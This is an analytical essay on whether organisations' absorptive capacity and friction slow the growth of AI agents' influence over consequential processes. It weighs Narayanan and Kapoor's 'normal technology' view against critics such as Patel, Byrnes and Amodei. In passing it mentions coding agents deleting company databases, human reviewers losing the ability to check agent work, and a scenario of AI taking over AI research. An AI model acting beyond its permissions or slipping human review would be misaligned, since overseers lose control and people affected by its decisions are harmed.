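# Does organisational absorptive capacity slow how fast AI agents gain real-world influence?

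## What absorptive capacity is, and what it would mean for it to slow AI agents

Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. The term comes from management research, where scholars use it to explain why firms with access to the same technology get very different results. The same question arises for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and taking actions. An agent that a company can buy may be able to process an invoice, change a database or pay a customer. Whether it does depends on people at the company, who have to choose the product, check its security, connect it to internal systems and decide what it may do without approval.

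If organisations need years to hand agents serious work, regulators and researchers have years to find faults in the agents before much depends on them. They have far less time if organisations need only months, or if agents become important without anyone deciding that they should. The concern is with consequential processes, meaning those whose errors or misuse would seriously affect money, safety, rights, infrastructure or the development of AI. An agent that books meeting rooms could spread to every office in a country without being involved in any of these processes.

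### The original theory

Most later research uses the concept in the form Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave it in *Absorptive Capacity*. They argued that a firm's ability to use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows about related matters. Their argument starts from the psychology of individual learning. People store new ideas by linking them to old ones, so people who already have more related ideas learn faster. In one experiment they cite, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students for whom LISP was the first, partly because the Pascal students had a better grasp of what programming concepts mean.

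A firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its employees can learn. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues. A gatekeeper helps only if those colleagues have enough background to understand the translation. When a technology changes fast and unpredictably, a single central gatekeeper works badly, because nobody can tell in advance which department will need a given piece of news. Capacity is also hard to buy, because new hires, consultants and acquired companies may know the technology but don't know the firm's own routines, which are mostly unwritten and can be learned only by working there.

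This makes the capacity depend on a firm's past. Knowledge gained in one period makes it easier to learn more in the next, and it helps managers judge which new developments will prove important. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses both advantages. It misses early signs that it should start investing again, and by the time it notices them, catching up is harder. Cohen and Levinthal call the extreme case "lockout", where the firm may never absorb new knowledge in that field, however valuable, even though each of its decisions was reasonable.

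Their statistical test of the theory is indirect. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to be able to learn from others, they should do more of it where learning is harder. Data on up to 1,719 business lines fitted this prediction. The more an industry drew on basic science, whose findings are seldom tailored to a firm's needs, the more its firms spent on research relative to sales. The corresponding estimate for applied science was slightly below zero. So firms seem to pay for the ability to learn, but we can't work out from research budgets how many months a firm loses without it.

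Near the end of the article, Cohen and Levinthal wrote that they expected an innovation fully built into equipment to spread faster than one that demands expertise from its users, and they gave "user friendly" computers as an example. An AI agent partly fits both descriptions. It arrives finished, over an internet connection, and a clerk can instruct it in ordinary English, but someone has to supply the firm's unwritten rules. How strongly the 1990 theory applies to agents therefore depends on how much of this information someone still has to supply.

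### From hearing about an agent to relying on one

Zahra and George (2002), in an article also titled *Absorptive Capacity*, split the ability into four steps: acquiring outside knowledge, assimilating it, transforming it and exploiting it. For example, an insurer might want an agent to settle household claims, such as those for burst pipes and stolen bicycles.

Acquisition is finding and obtaining the knowledge. The head of claims learns that such agents exist, compares vendors and signs a licence. Assimilation is understanding it. Claims handlers run the agent on old files, see where its decisions differ from theirs and work out why. Transformation is combining the new knowledge with what the firm already has. The insurer must write down for the first time when a claim seems suspicious, for example, or when a long-standing customer gets the benefit of the doubt. It must also decide what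 work its handlers will do if they no longer handle most claims. Exploitation is putting the result into routine operation, so that the agent pays actual claims.

Zahra and George grouped acquisition and assimilation as *potential* capacity, and transformation and exploitation as *realised* capacity. An insurer that runs excellent pilots but never lets the agent handle live claims has a lot of potential capacity but little realised capacity. Zahra and George treated the ratio of realised to potential capacity as a measure of how efficiently a firm puts what it has learned to use.

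In terms of what the agent can actually do, the insurer's path looks like this.

| Stage | What happens at the insurer | What the agent can do to a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model available | A developer releases a capable agent | Nothing |
| Licence | Procurement signs; security staff vet the vendor | Nothing |
| Pilot | Handlers test the agent on closed claims | Nothing, since the insurer has already settled them |
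| Connection to live systems | Engineers open policy records and claim files to the agent | Recommend a decision to a handler |
| Permission to act | The agent pays or refuses claims under £1,000; a handler checks each one afterwards | Settle small claims, subject to correction |
| Reduced human review | Handlers check one small claim in fifty | Settle most small claims with nobody looking |

*The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) describes a similar sequence for companies in general: model selection, integration with existing systems, governance, redesign of work, adoption by staff and measurable business value. Costa works for HCLTech, a technology services firm, and draws partly on experience of leading such deployments. The paper treats each stage as a gate at which some projects fail. If 60% of projects pass each of the six gates, fewer than 5% pass them all. Costa says the pass rates in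 the model are illustrative, so the model shows how a low success rate could arise but is not evidence that the rate is low.

The evidence is better on where the difficulty lies inside an organisation. *Managing Potential and Realized Absorptive Capacity* (Jansen, van den Bosch and Volberda, 2005) used data from a financial services firm to study 462 organisational units. Cross-departmental teams, job rotation and a wider say in decisions mainly raised potential capacity, while close ties among staff and the ways units introduced newcomers to shared habits mainly raised realised capacity. An insurer could therefore become good at spotting and understanding agents but remain poor at putting them to work.

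Case studies suggest one reason for the gap. In *Absorptive Capacity in Practice*, Easterby-Smith, Graca and colleagues tested Zahra and George's model through interviews and observation at three organisations. One was a British internet company with fewer than 200 employees that bought ten struggling rivals in two years. The early purchases went smoothly. One of them brought in a data centre, and nobody's job changed. The fifth purchase brought in a better way of looking after existing customers, which called the company's own direct sales team into question. Managers fought over it, which delayed the change, but the company eventually closed the direct sales department. An AI agent that drafts letters for an insurer's claims handlers resembles the data centre, but the insurer should expect the same kind of argument over an agent that settles the claims.

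Real organisations do not always take the four steps in order, and AI may take some of them instead of people. Pedota (2026), in *Minds and machines*, points out that research on absorptive capacity has assumed for three decades that only humans do a firm's learning. From 40 interviews at eight Italian firms that put AI at the centre of their business, Pedota concludes that a firm's accumulated data now forms part of its absorptive capacity, because AI systems can find patterns in it without the prior knowledge a person would need. On that view, an insurer with twenty years of clean claim files starts ahead of one with paper records, even if the staff of both know equally little about AI. The agent might also do some of the absorbing itself, for instance by inferring the handlers' unwritten rules from past decisions. However, all eight firms sell AI as well as use it, and all had fewer than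 250 employees, so what they found easy may be harder for a large insurer with several generations of software.

Lack of understanding is only one source of delay. Organisational friction is anything inside an organisation that delays its use of an available technology, including procurement, security review, retraining, redesign of work and resistance. The insurer might understand agents well and still wait eight months for its lawyers. Separating absorptive capacity from friction also helps avoid a circular argument. If the only sign of a firm's low absorptive capacity is that it uses few agents, low capacity cannot explain why it uses few agents. Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006), in *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, analysed 289 papers and concluded that researchers had treated the concept, an abstraction, as if it were a thing.

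### Why adoption is not influence

Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology. The insurer adopted its agent when it signed the licence, and a survey would have counted it as an adopter from that day, two stages before the agent could affect anybody's claim. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) point out in *The Agentic Economy* that a firm may use AI tools without delegating any economically meaningful agency to them. They add that there are not yet harmonised worldwide data on delegated tasks and human override, which is one reason discussions of AI's spread rely so heavily on adoption figures.

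Influence is the degree to which an agent's actions determine the outcome of a consequential process. Four measures give a workable picture of it.

The first measure, and the easiest to look up, is the scope of permitted actions, such as whether the agent may read files, make recommendations, refuse a claim or send money. The second is the stakes of each action, which are higher for a claim to rebuild a house than for a £300 bicycle claim. The third is reversibility, meaning whether anyone can undo an action once they spot the mistake. The insurer can correct an underpayment with a second transfer, but a family whose flood claim was wrongly refused may have sold the house by the time the appeal succeeds. The last is how often a person reviews what the agent does, which ranges from every action to a small sample to none.

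Adoption and influence can move separately. Suppose one insurer has 5,000 employees who use an agent to summarise correspondence, and another has a single agent that refuses injury claims with no review. The first has far more adoption, but the second has given an agent far more influence, and over people who never chose to deal with it. Business value is also a poor guide to influence, because an agent can decide thousands of claims at a company that makes no money from using it and would count as a failure at the last of Costa's gates.

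Influence also differs from authority, which means the actions an agent may take without a person approving each one. At the connection stage, the insurer's agent can only make recommendations, so it has no authority over payments. But if a handler with ninety files to clear accepts every recommendation after a glance, the agent in effect decides the claims. Counting reviews would still suggest full human control. The fourth measure therefore needs another figure alongside it, such as how often reviewers change the result and whether they catch deliberately planted errors.

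### Delay and slower growth

People who say that organisations will slow AI agents down may mean that the agents' influence will begin later, or that it will grow more slowly once it begins. A small model separates these two effects.

Let C(t) be the capability of the best available agents at time t. Let L(t) be the adoption lag, the time between an agent's becoming available and its use, here use with real permission to act. Influence at time t then reflects the capability of some earlier date:

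I(t) = C(t − L(t))

The rate at which influence grows follows by differentiation:

I′(t) = (1 − L′(t)) × C′(t − L(t))

Here L′ is the rate at which the lag is changing. Influence repeats capability's past growth at (1 − L′) times the original speed.

A constant lag, however long, delays influence without slowing its growth. If the lag stays at 24 months, for example, L′ is zero and the multiplier is 1, so influence follows the same curve as capability two years later. If capability leaps in 2026, influence leaps in 2028.

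Influence grows more slowly only if the lag lengthens. If the lag lengthens by six months every year, L′ is 0.5 and influence advances by only six months' worth of capability progress each year. If it lengthens by a full year every year, influence stops growing, because the organisation keeps using the same generation of agents while newer ones improve. This is Cohen and Levinthal's lockout, expressed as a time lag.

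A shrinking lag, by contrast, makes influence grow faster than capability. Suppose the lag falls from 24 months to 6 within one year. Influence reflects the capability of two years earlier when the year starts, and the capability of month 6 of that same year when it ends. It has covered 30 months of capability progress in 12 months, or 2.5 times the ordinary pace. If capability doubles every year, influence grows more than fivefold during that year. Someone who had concluded from two quiet years that organisations hold agents back would be unprepared for the third. This faster growth cannot last, because the lag cannot fall below zero, but most of the delay will have gone by the time it ends.

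The theory of absorptive capacity gives some reason to expect such a fall. Much of what the insurer does before its agent pays a claim is complementary investment, which is spending on the skills, data, processes and management that a technology needs before it brings benefits. The insurer cleans its records, writes down its rules and builds the link to the payment system once. When a better model comes out, the insurer may be able to swap it in within weeks. Cohen and Levinthal described this cumulative effect, in which capacity built in one period makes learning easier in the next. Zahra and George add that crises, radical innovations and changes in government policy can push firms to seek outside knowledge. For example, a storm that brings 40,000 claims in a week might shorten the insurer's lag more than three years of strategic planning would.

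The model leaves out a lot. It treats capability as a single quantity, though an agent may read policies well and judge photographs of water damage badly. It also uses one lag, while an economy has thousands, and an average can mislead. If a few banks, grid operators or AI developers move quickly, their lag matters more than that of the median firm. The model's curve is smooth, but in the insurer's path influence stays at zero for three stages and then jumps. The figures of 24 and 6 months only illustrate the arithmetic. Realistic figures have to come from evidence on past technologies and on the permissions that firms now grant.

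Two omissions are more serious. The equation lets the lag vary over time but doesn't specify what changes it, and one cause may be capability itself. Better agents could shorten the lag because they need less preparation, or lengthen it because managers hesitate longer before granting them greater powers. The model also assumes that AI gains influence only once the organisation adopts it. But a claims handler who pastes a difficult file into a personal AI subscription and copies out the answer gives an AI system some influence over that claim while the insurer's own project is still with procurement.

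## The view that organisations will keep AI's influence to a slow pace

On one view, people and institutions determine the adoption lag, and better AI does little to shorten it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people in control throughout.

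### Four stages, each with its own limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its wider spread, along with any changes in firms, laws and norms it requires.

They see some limits on invention, including computing costs and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. But they say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the later stages have their own limits.

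Innovation is slow wherever developers can learn only from real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved in a loop, but theirs depended on real driving. Better software let the cars drive in more conditions, which produced data that improved the software further. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much the driving could expand in each round. In office work, the obstacle is more often unwritten knowledge, which an AI product may have to learn separately in each organisation, as the new employees described by Cohen and Levinthal did.

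Adoption takes time, even when a free product can reach everyone in a day, because people have to change how they work and find out what can go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but their use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect diffusion, the last stage, to be slower still, and their main precedent is the electrification of factories, which took about 40 years to raise productivity much. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that diffusion had not really begun even in software engineering, where coding agents spread early.

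A constant lag, however long, delays influence without slowing its growth, so the view also depends on a limit to how much change organisations can absorb each year. If capability advances three times as fast as organisations can absorb it, influence grows at a third of capability's speed and the lag lengthens by eight months every year. The self-driving example shows how such a limit could arise, since road testing still had to expand step by step even when the software improved.

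### Why the riskiest uses should come last

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be slowest to adopt AI where mistakes do serious harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 ways organisations predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical methods, typically a regression on a few hand-picked variables. Complex machine learning was rare, and they found no use of transformers, the design behind today's language models.

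They think safety explains much of this, because testers cannot foresee every situation in which a complex model will be used. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the hospital software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in internal tests. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly flagging cases that doctors had already identified. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms.

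This is a good reason for caution, but hospitals were already using the tool when it missed those cases, so safety concerns had not kept it away from patients. The list of 50 uses has a similar weakness. It shows that new methods are slow to replace old ones in these fields, but not that automated predictions are slow to gain influence. Narayanan and Kapoor note that such uses have proliferated, and a simple regression can have as much effect as a transformer on whether someone goes to prison.

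Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for agents that have to earn trust. They argue that a system will have to perform reliably in less critical work before anyone gives it access to consequential decisions, and that a system that takes instructions too literally will fail at that earlier stage. Regulation adds to the delay. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses.

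In the keynote, Narayanan presented measurements of how far agents are from earning that trust. His group tested models that three leading AI companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes whether an agent performs the same way each time, copes with small changes in its surroundings, can tell when it has failed, and fails in ways that people can fix.

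A firm deciding which tasks to give an agent needs to know whether the agent's failures are predictable. An agent that gets 70% of insurance claims right might always succeed with burst pipes and always fail with floods, so the insurer can give it the burst pipes. If it instead fails unpredictably on 30% of every kind of claim, the insurer can't safely give it any of them. According to Narayanan, none of the agent benchmarks his group examined distinguished between these two cases.

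However, reliability is a property of the agent, and Narayanan hopes it will keep improving. If unreliability causes much of the lag, better AI will shorten it. The slow pace will last only if some barriers would remain even if agents made no mistakes.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), sets out what those barriers might be. They chose software engineering, which ought to be a hard case for their view because AI is most capable in software, adoption has been exceptionally fast and few regulations restrict it.

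They divide the work into three layers. Deciding means framing the problem, finding out what users need and specifying what to build. Executing means designing the software and writing the code. Delivering means testing, integrating and maintaining the software, and answering for the result. Engineers move back and forth between the layers during a project.

AI mainly speeds up the writing of code. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this saves less labour than it might seem to, because writing code was never the bottleneck. A 2019 review they cite found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on it, depending on the study. They also cite a study of GitHub users in which agents increased the amount of code far more than the number of software releases. Supervising agents also takes effort, and the developer Simon Willison has described being mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

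Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to go on making decisions because firms compete. Once AI can make a certain decision well, every rival can use AI to make it too, so making it well no longer gives a firm an advantage. People then move on to decisions that AI can't yet make. Software also keeps getting more complex, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such decisions to run out.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that delivery stays with people because someone has to be accountable for it. They say today's AI is so unreliable that shipping critical software without understanding it would threaten a company's survival. If AI becomes reliable, societies can still insist that a person answers for the result. For example, someone whose flood claim an insurer has wrongly refused can take the insurer to court, however good its AI agent is. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same pattern holds for most knowledge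 work. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

The argument from competition gives more reason to expect that people will keep their jobs than that they will keep control. Even if people always have something left to decide, AI could make a growing share of decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the range of decisions people can delegate to AI grows over time. An insurer's managers might hand over small claims to AI agents this year, large claims next year and pricing the year after, moving each time to a broader question. The managers would all still have jobs, but the agents' influence would have grown at every step.

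### Friction as a choice

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about accountability is a proposal as well as a forecast. They believe that societies can choose to keep people accountable through law, policy and shared norms, and that this is a better way to control the pace of AI's effects than slowing the development of models. On this view, some organisational friction is deliberate. For example, a bank may spend six months on a liability review because legislators and courts have made its mistakes expensive.

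They do not want a person to approve every action. In the 2025 essay, they warn that this usually removes the benefit of automation, so either reviewers start approving actions without properly checking them or the firm loses to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, limits on the data and tools an agent can access, and reversible actions.

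Narayanan and Kapoor also think markets often reward care. Among self-driving companies, Waymo was cautious and now leads. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety culture. They believe safety helped to cause these outcomes. *Lab vs. Life*, a critical reading on the blog Second Thoughts, uses Uber to make the opposite point. Uber disregarded taxi laws on its way to success, and firms or countries that are equally bold with AI could outcompete cautious ones. Both examples may be sound, because a car crash is far more visible than the harm from an unlicensed taxi.

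*Lab vs. Life* reduces the thesis to one prediction and one choice. It predicts that no fast path leads to AI so general and intelligent that it stops behaving like past technologies. The choice is to keep people in the loop, even though the temptation to remove them will grow as AI improves.

Governments would have to make much of that choice. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that decades of added veto points and procedure have hampered the US government's ability to act. Yet their preferred defences against misuse need legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. If the government cannot provide these, the only friction left will be whatever organisations happen to have.

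This kind of friction doesn't reliably slow the most dangerous uses of AI. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Meanwhile, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to protecting existing arrangements for their own sake.

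### What would count against the view

In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis as a causal chain. AI affects society when people deploy it, so people have many chances to shape the effects. They call this version a very weak claim and "almost tautological", which makes it nearly impossible to refute. They also say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it.

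The timescale is easier to test. It would be hard to defend if, within two or three years of capable agents becoming available, many organisations let them run consequential processes with little review. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation. Continued slow adoption would be weaker evidence for their timescale than it seems, because a long but shrinking lag would also produce a few years of slow adoption at first.

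High usage figures alone would not refute this view. In their guide, its proponents insist that deployment, which makes a capability available, is different from diffusion. An American Medical Association survey, for instance, found that most doctors use AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

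Another of the guide's examples is less helpful to the thesis. Almost a year after "thinking" models first appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. GPT-5 then added a switch that chose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as a success for product design, which they count as part of innovation. But a year's lag largely disappeared because OpenAI changed a default, without users learning anything or changing their habits. A vendor whose product is already inside a firm may be able to expand an agent's powers in the same way, by changing a default.

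Critics have also asked what happens if AI begins to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so a better design cannot remove them. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement succeeds. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that the framework holds "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs. This is a large exception for anyone concerned with oversight, because AI development is itself consequential. A company that uses its own agents for research also doesn't have to buy them through a procurement department or rely on a vendor to explain them.

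In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can do everything that people can, including managing other AIs. Theahura sees no reason why it couldn't, since companies can pay people to record themselves at work and then train models on the recordings. That would weaken the argument from unwritten knowledge, because a recording can capture habits that nobody wrote down, but it would not affect the argument from accountability.

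### Whether the evidence concerns jobs or control

Most of the evidence in the software essay concerns employment. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none said it was. By late May 2026 one had, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of software engineers was still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have been without AI.

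These figures are useful in a debate about unemployment, but they are weak evidence about control. An insurer could keep all its claims handlers while they all accepted whatever the agent recommended.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer less evidence on control itself. They describe reports of badly supervised coding agents deleting company databases as "man bites dog" stories, which spread because such carelessness is unusual. They may be right, but news reports are a poor guide to how often agents go unsupervised, because some errors are harder to notice than a missing database. A wrongly refused claim, for example, looks like any other refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nobody can currently detect a rise in poorly supervised, high-stakes use of AI, and call this one of the most critical gaps in the data.

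They partly answer this in their guide, where they explain that their economic argument depends on barriers to diffusion, while their safety argument depends mainly on the claim that people can control AI systems without first solving the problem of giving them the right goals. A reader can therefore accept one argument and reject the other. That is fair, but it also means that slow job losses do not support their claim about safety.

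Derek Thompson, a journalist, took that mixed position in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he agrees with them about jobs but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They point out in reply that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. So even strong organisational friction slows only the organisations that have it.

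### When reviewers cannot check the work

Narayanan and Kapoor say software takes so long to deliver because the engineers who answer for it need to understand it. But the law can hold a company liable whether or not anyone there understood what its agents did, so the company can treat liability as an expense. An insurer, for example, may stop checking each claim if paying for the occasional lawsuit is cheaper.

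That penalty deters companies only when victims can trace the harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor show by comparing transport with social media. Investigators can usually link a crash to a faulty product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers quickly. Harm from the algorithms that choose what people see online is much harder to attribute. Competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely on such algorithms more heavily, and regulators were slow to act. An AI agent that refuses a few too many valid claims is closer to the social media case.

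Narayanan recognises that people may lose the ability to check AI's work. He warns against using agents as black boxes, and against a "dependence spiral" in which people who rely on AI for tasks they haven't mastered lose what little skill they had. His remedy is to master a task before using AI for it, and he spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working, which is more time than most insurers will give their claims handlers.

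Similar doubts apply to chief executives. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to expect them to defer to AI on most or all big decisions. In his keynote he called a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", even if the AI behaves well, and said that politics should prevent it. The two futures differ greatly in law, because in the first shareholders and the courts can still hold a human executive to account. But if that executive cannot tell good advice from bad, the AI has much the same influence in both.

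## The view that capable agents will need little absorbing

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electric motor, and engineers had to rebuild whole factories before motors became worthwhile. Their critics think a sufficiently capable agent would do most of the adapting itself, like a new employee who learns where things are and starts work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some researchers predict such "drop-in remote workers", and that forecasts differ partly because it is hard to predict how well firms will adapt.

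### Immigrants and machines

In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) suggests asking how skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants find a place in an economy at once, since artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do whatever they do. He defines AGI as AI that can do on its own the kinds of things ambitious adults do, such as starting a company or learning a new skill, and said that it did not exist yet. Economists tend instead to class AGI as capital, like an injection-moulding machine, and new machines take a long time to spread.

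A forecast depends heavily on which of these comparisons it starts from. In *Big tech transitions are slow*, Crawford (2024) guessed from the history of steam engines and electric motors that the transition to AI would take decades. One reader replied that this follows if AI is a new technology, but that an educated, enterprising immigrant settles in within years, months or even weeks. Unlike a steam engine, which people have to find a use for, an immigrant looks for work.

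Replacing a worker can also be quicker than giving that worker a new tool. In another reply to Crawford, the writer behind Gwern.net described asking artists about decorative initial letters for the site's essays. A good set might have cost thousands of dollars and taken months of correspondence. The writer gave up on artists the same night that image generators became good enough. But a personal website has no legal department, and an ugly letter does no harm.

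A third commenter doubted that the typical immigrant settles in so fast. The commenter estimated that fewer than one in ten thousand newcomers are soon running an important desk at JPMorgan Chase. Most can find odd jobs quickly, but employers take longer to trust them with important work. Byrnes's comparison is therefore better support for the view that AI agents will be adopted quickly than for the view that they will gain influence quickly.

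### Missing capability or slow organisations

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes Byrnes's question and uses it to explain why AI had yet to have much economic effect outside coding. He thinks the models lacked the necessary abilities, and he calls the common explanation, slow diffusion, "cope" (slang for a comforting excuse). If the models had matched human workers, he argues, firms would have taken them on more easily than they take on people.

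He gives several reasons. An agent could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, and pick up whatever the firm's other agents had already learned. Hiring would also be less risky, because employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, but a firm that has vetted one agent can run more copies of it. An insurer's agent, for example, could read twenty years of claim files in a morning. If one copy discovered that a certain builder inflates his quotes, the others would know too. After a storm, the insurer could add five hundred copies instead of recruiting temporary staff.

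Patel's argument suggests a second explanation for a slow start. Agents may have little influence because organisations are slow to adopt them even though they are capable, in which case their influence will probably keep growing slowly. Or they may not yet be capable enough, in which case the adoption lag has hardly been tested, and their influence will stay low until they can do whole jobs and then rise abruptly. Patel expects the rise to be steep, partly because people vary enormously in ability while the models available at any one time are about equally capable, so once a model matches the best people in a field, every customer can use it.

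Patel's best evidence comes from his own business. In his interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he told Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that he had spent years building AI tools for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript. The models did the job about 70% as well as he wanted, and he couldn't coach them to improve, so he still hired people. Organisational friction can hardly explain this, because Patel is a keen buyer and doesn't have to get purchases past a large company's compliance department. But we can't tell from one small business what slows AI adoption at a bank.

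Patel thinks agents lack the ability to learn on the job. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks the researcher missed why people are useful. A laboratory doesn't want to train a model for each small task, and the laboratory next door may prepare its slides differently. Until agents can learn such tasks from ordinary instructions, someone has to make the complementary investments. Patel thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years, while Amodei saw a good chance of solving it within one or two.

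Patel also argues from revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and in late 2025 he put AI companies' revenue about four orders of magnitude below what it would be if their models could do the same work. This is weaker evidence, because competition could make capable agents cheap. If agents took over work for which people now earn $50 trillion a year, but competition drove the price down to 1% of those wages, AI companies would take in only $500 billion a year. That is still many times what they earned in 2025, which suggests that something besides low prices was holding revenue down, but the gap doesn't show how much of that was a lack of capability.

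### Agents that do their own integration

Much of the work between buying an agent and relying on it is engineering. Someone has to write and test connectors, the software that links the agent to a firm's records, and document how everything works. Another reply to Crawford is that this work takes a fixed number of skilled engineering hours, which people had to supply for every earlier technology but a capable agent could supply for itself. The insurer's agent might build its own link to the payment system, test it on closed claims and write the manual.

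Amodei described a limit to this. A company may need to rewrite old checking software before the new system will work. The model can do the rewriting, but Amodei pointed out that a person still has to tell it to and change the security permissions.

Suppose the insurer's lag is 18 months, with ten spent on engineering and documentation and eight on legal review, security approval and persuading managers. If agents do the engineering and documentation ten times as fast, that work takes one month and the lag falls to nine. If they do it instantly, the lag is still eight months. The part of a process that nobody can speed up limits the benefit of speeding up the rest, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

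Influence would grow faster than capability while the lag fell from 18 months to eight, and then keep pace with it again.

| What the insurer needs | What a capable agent could do | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Its handlers' unwritten rules | Infer them from past decisions | Whether those are the rules it wants |
| Links to policy and payment systems | Write and test them | Which systems to open |
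| Extra handlers after a storm | Run as more copies | How many claims to settle unchecked |
| Grounds for trust | Build a record on closed claims | How good a record is good enough |
| Someone liable for mistakes | Log the reasons for each decision | Who answers to customers and courts |
| Permission to pay or refuse claims | Draft the case for granting it | Whether to grant it |

The agent can learn only from what the firm has on file. Patel suggested that coding agents had progressed so fast because code serves as an external memory, which other jobs may lack. Amodei answered that an agent can read the code and take in at once what a new programmer might need six months to understand. Insurance files are less complete than code. An experienced claims handler may notice a caller hesitating over the date of a burglary and ask one more question, but the file will show only that the handler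 refused the claim.

A board could take eight months or an afternoon to make the decisions in the right-hand column, and a very useful agent gives it a reason to decide quickly.

### Fast, but not infinitely fast

Amodei disagreed when Patel put the "cope" argument to him in February 2026. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but he thinks diffusion is a real limit and would remain one even for far more capable models. He pictures two steep curves, one for capability and one for its spread through the economy.

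His example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which a programmer can set up very easily. Enthusiastic individuals and young start-ups take up such a product many months before a large food company, where lawyers have to review it, security and compliance staff have to approve it, and someone has to provide it to everyone. The company's leaders, who are further from the technology, have to satisfy themselves that it is worth perhaps $50 million, then explain the decision to managers two levels down and plan how 3,000 developers will start using it.

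Amodei added that many large companies were taking shortcuts in their usual procurement process because they found Claude Code so productive. So a good enough product also shortens the human steps, which the calculation above leaves out.

Amodei thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be only one or two years away, but that trillions of dollars in revenue could take another one or two years, or at most five. He sells AI and benefits if people expect it to spread quickly, so his spending is better evidence than this forecast that he takes the lag seriously. Anthropic has to order computing capacity a year or two ahead. He said the company would go bankrupt if it ordered enough to support continued tenfold annual revenue growth and that growth came a year late.

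By his account, Anthropic's revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, reached $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025, and rose by a few billion more in January 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) predicted that growth would soon slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. Even that rate would be hard to reconcile with the idea that firms need decades to start buying AI.

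But revenue is weak evidence of control, because a customer pays the same price for an agent whether or not anyone reviews its work. The *Timelines Update* acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power an AI company devotes to customers. When Anthropic's staff use Claude to develop the next Claude, no customer pays for it, so one of the most consequential uses of AI doesn't appear in sales.

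### The boldest adopters

Patel and Byrnes argue that AI would spread quickly if it were capable enough. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, goes further and says AI is already spreading quickly. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that they miss this rapid spread because they study the most cautious users, when the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads.

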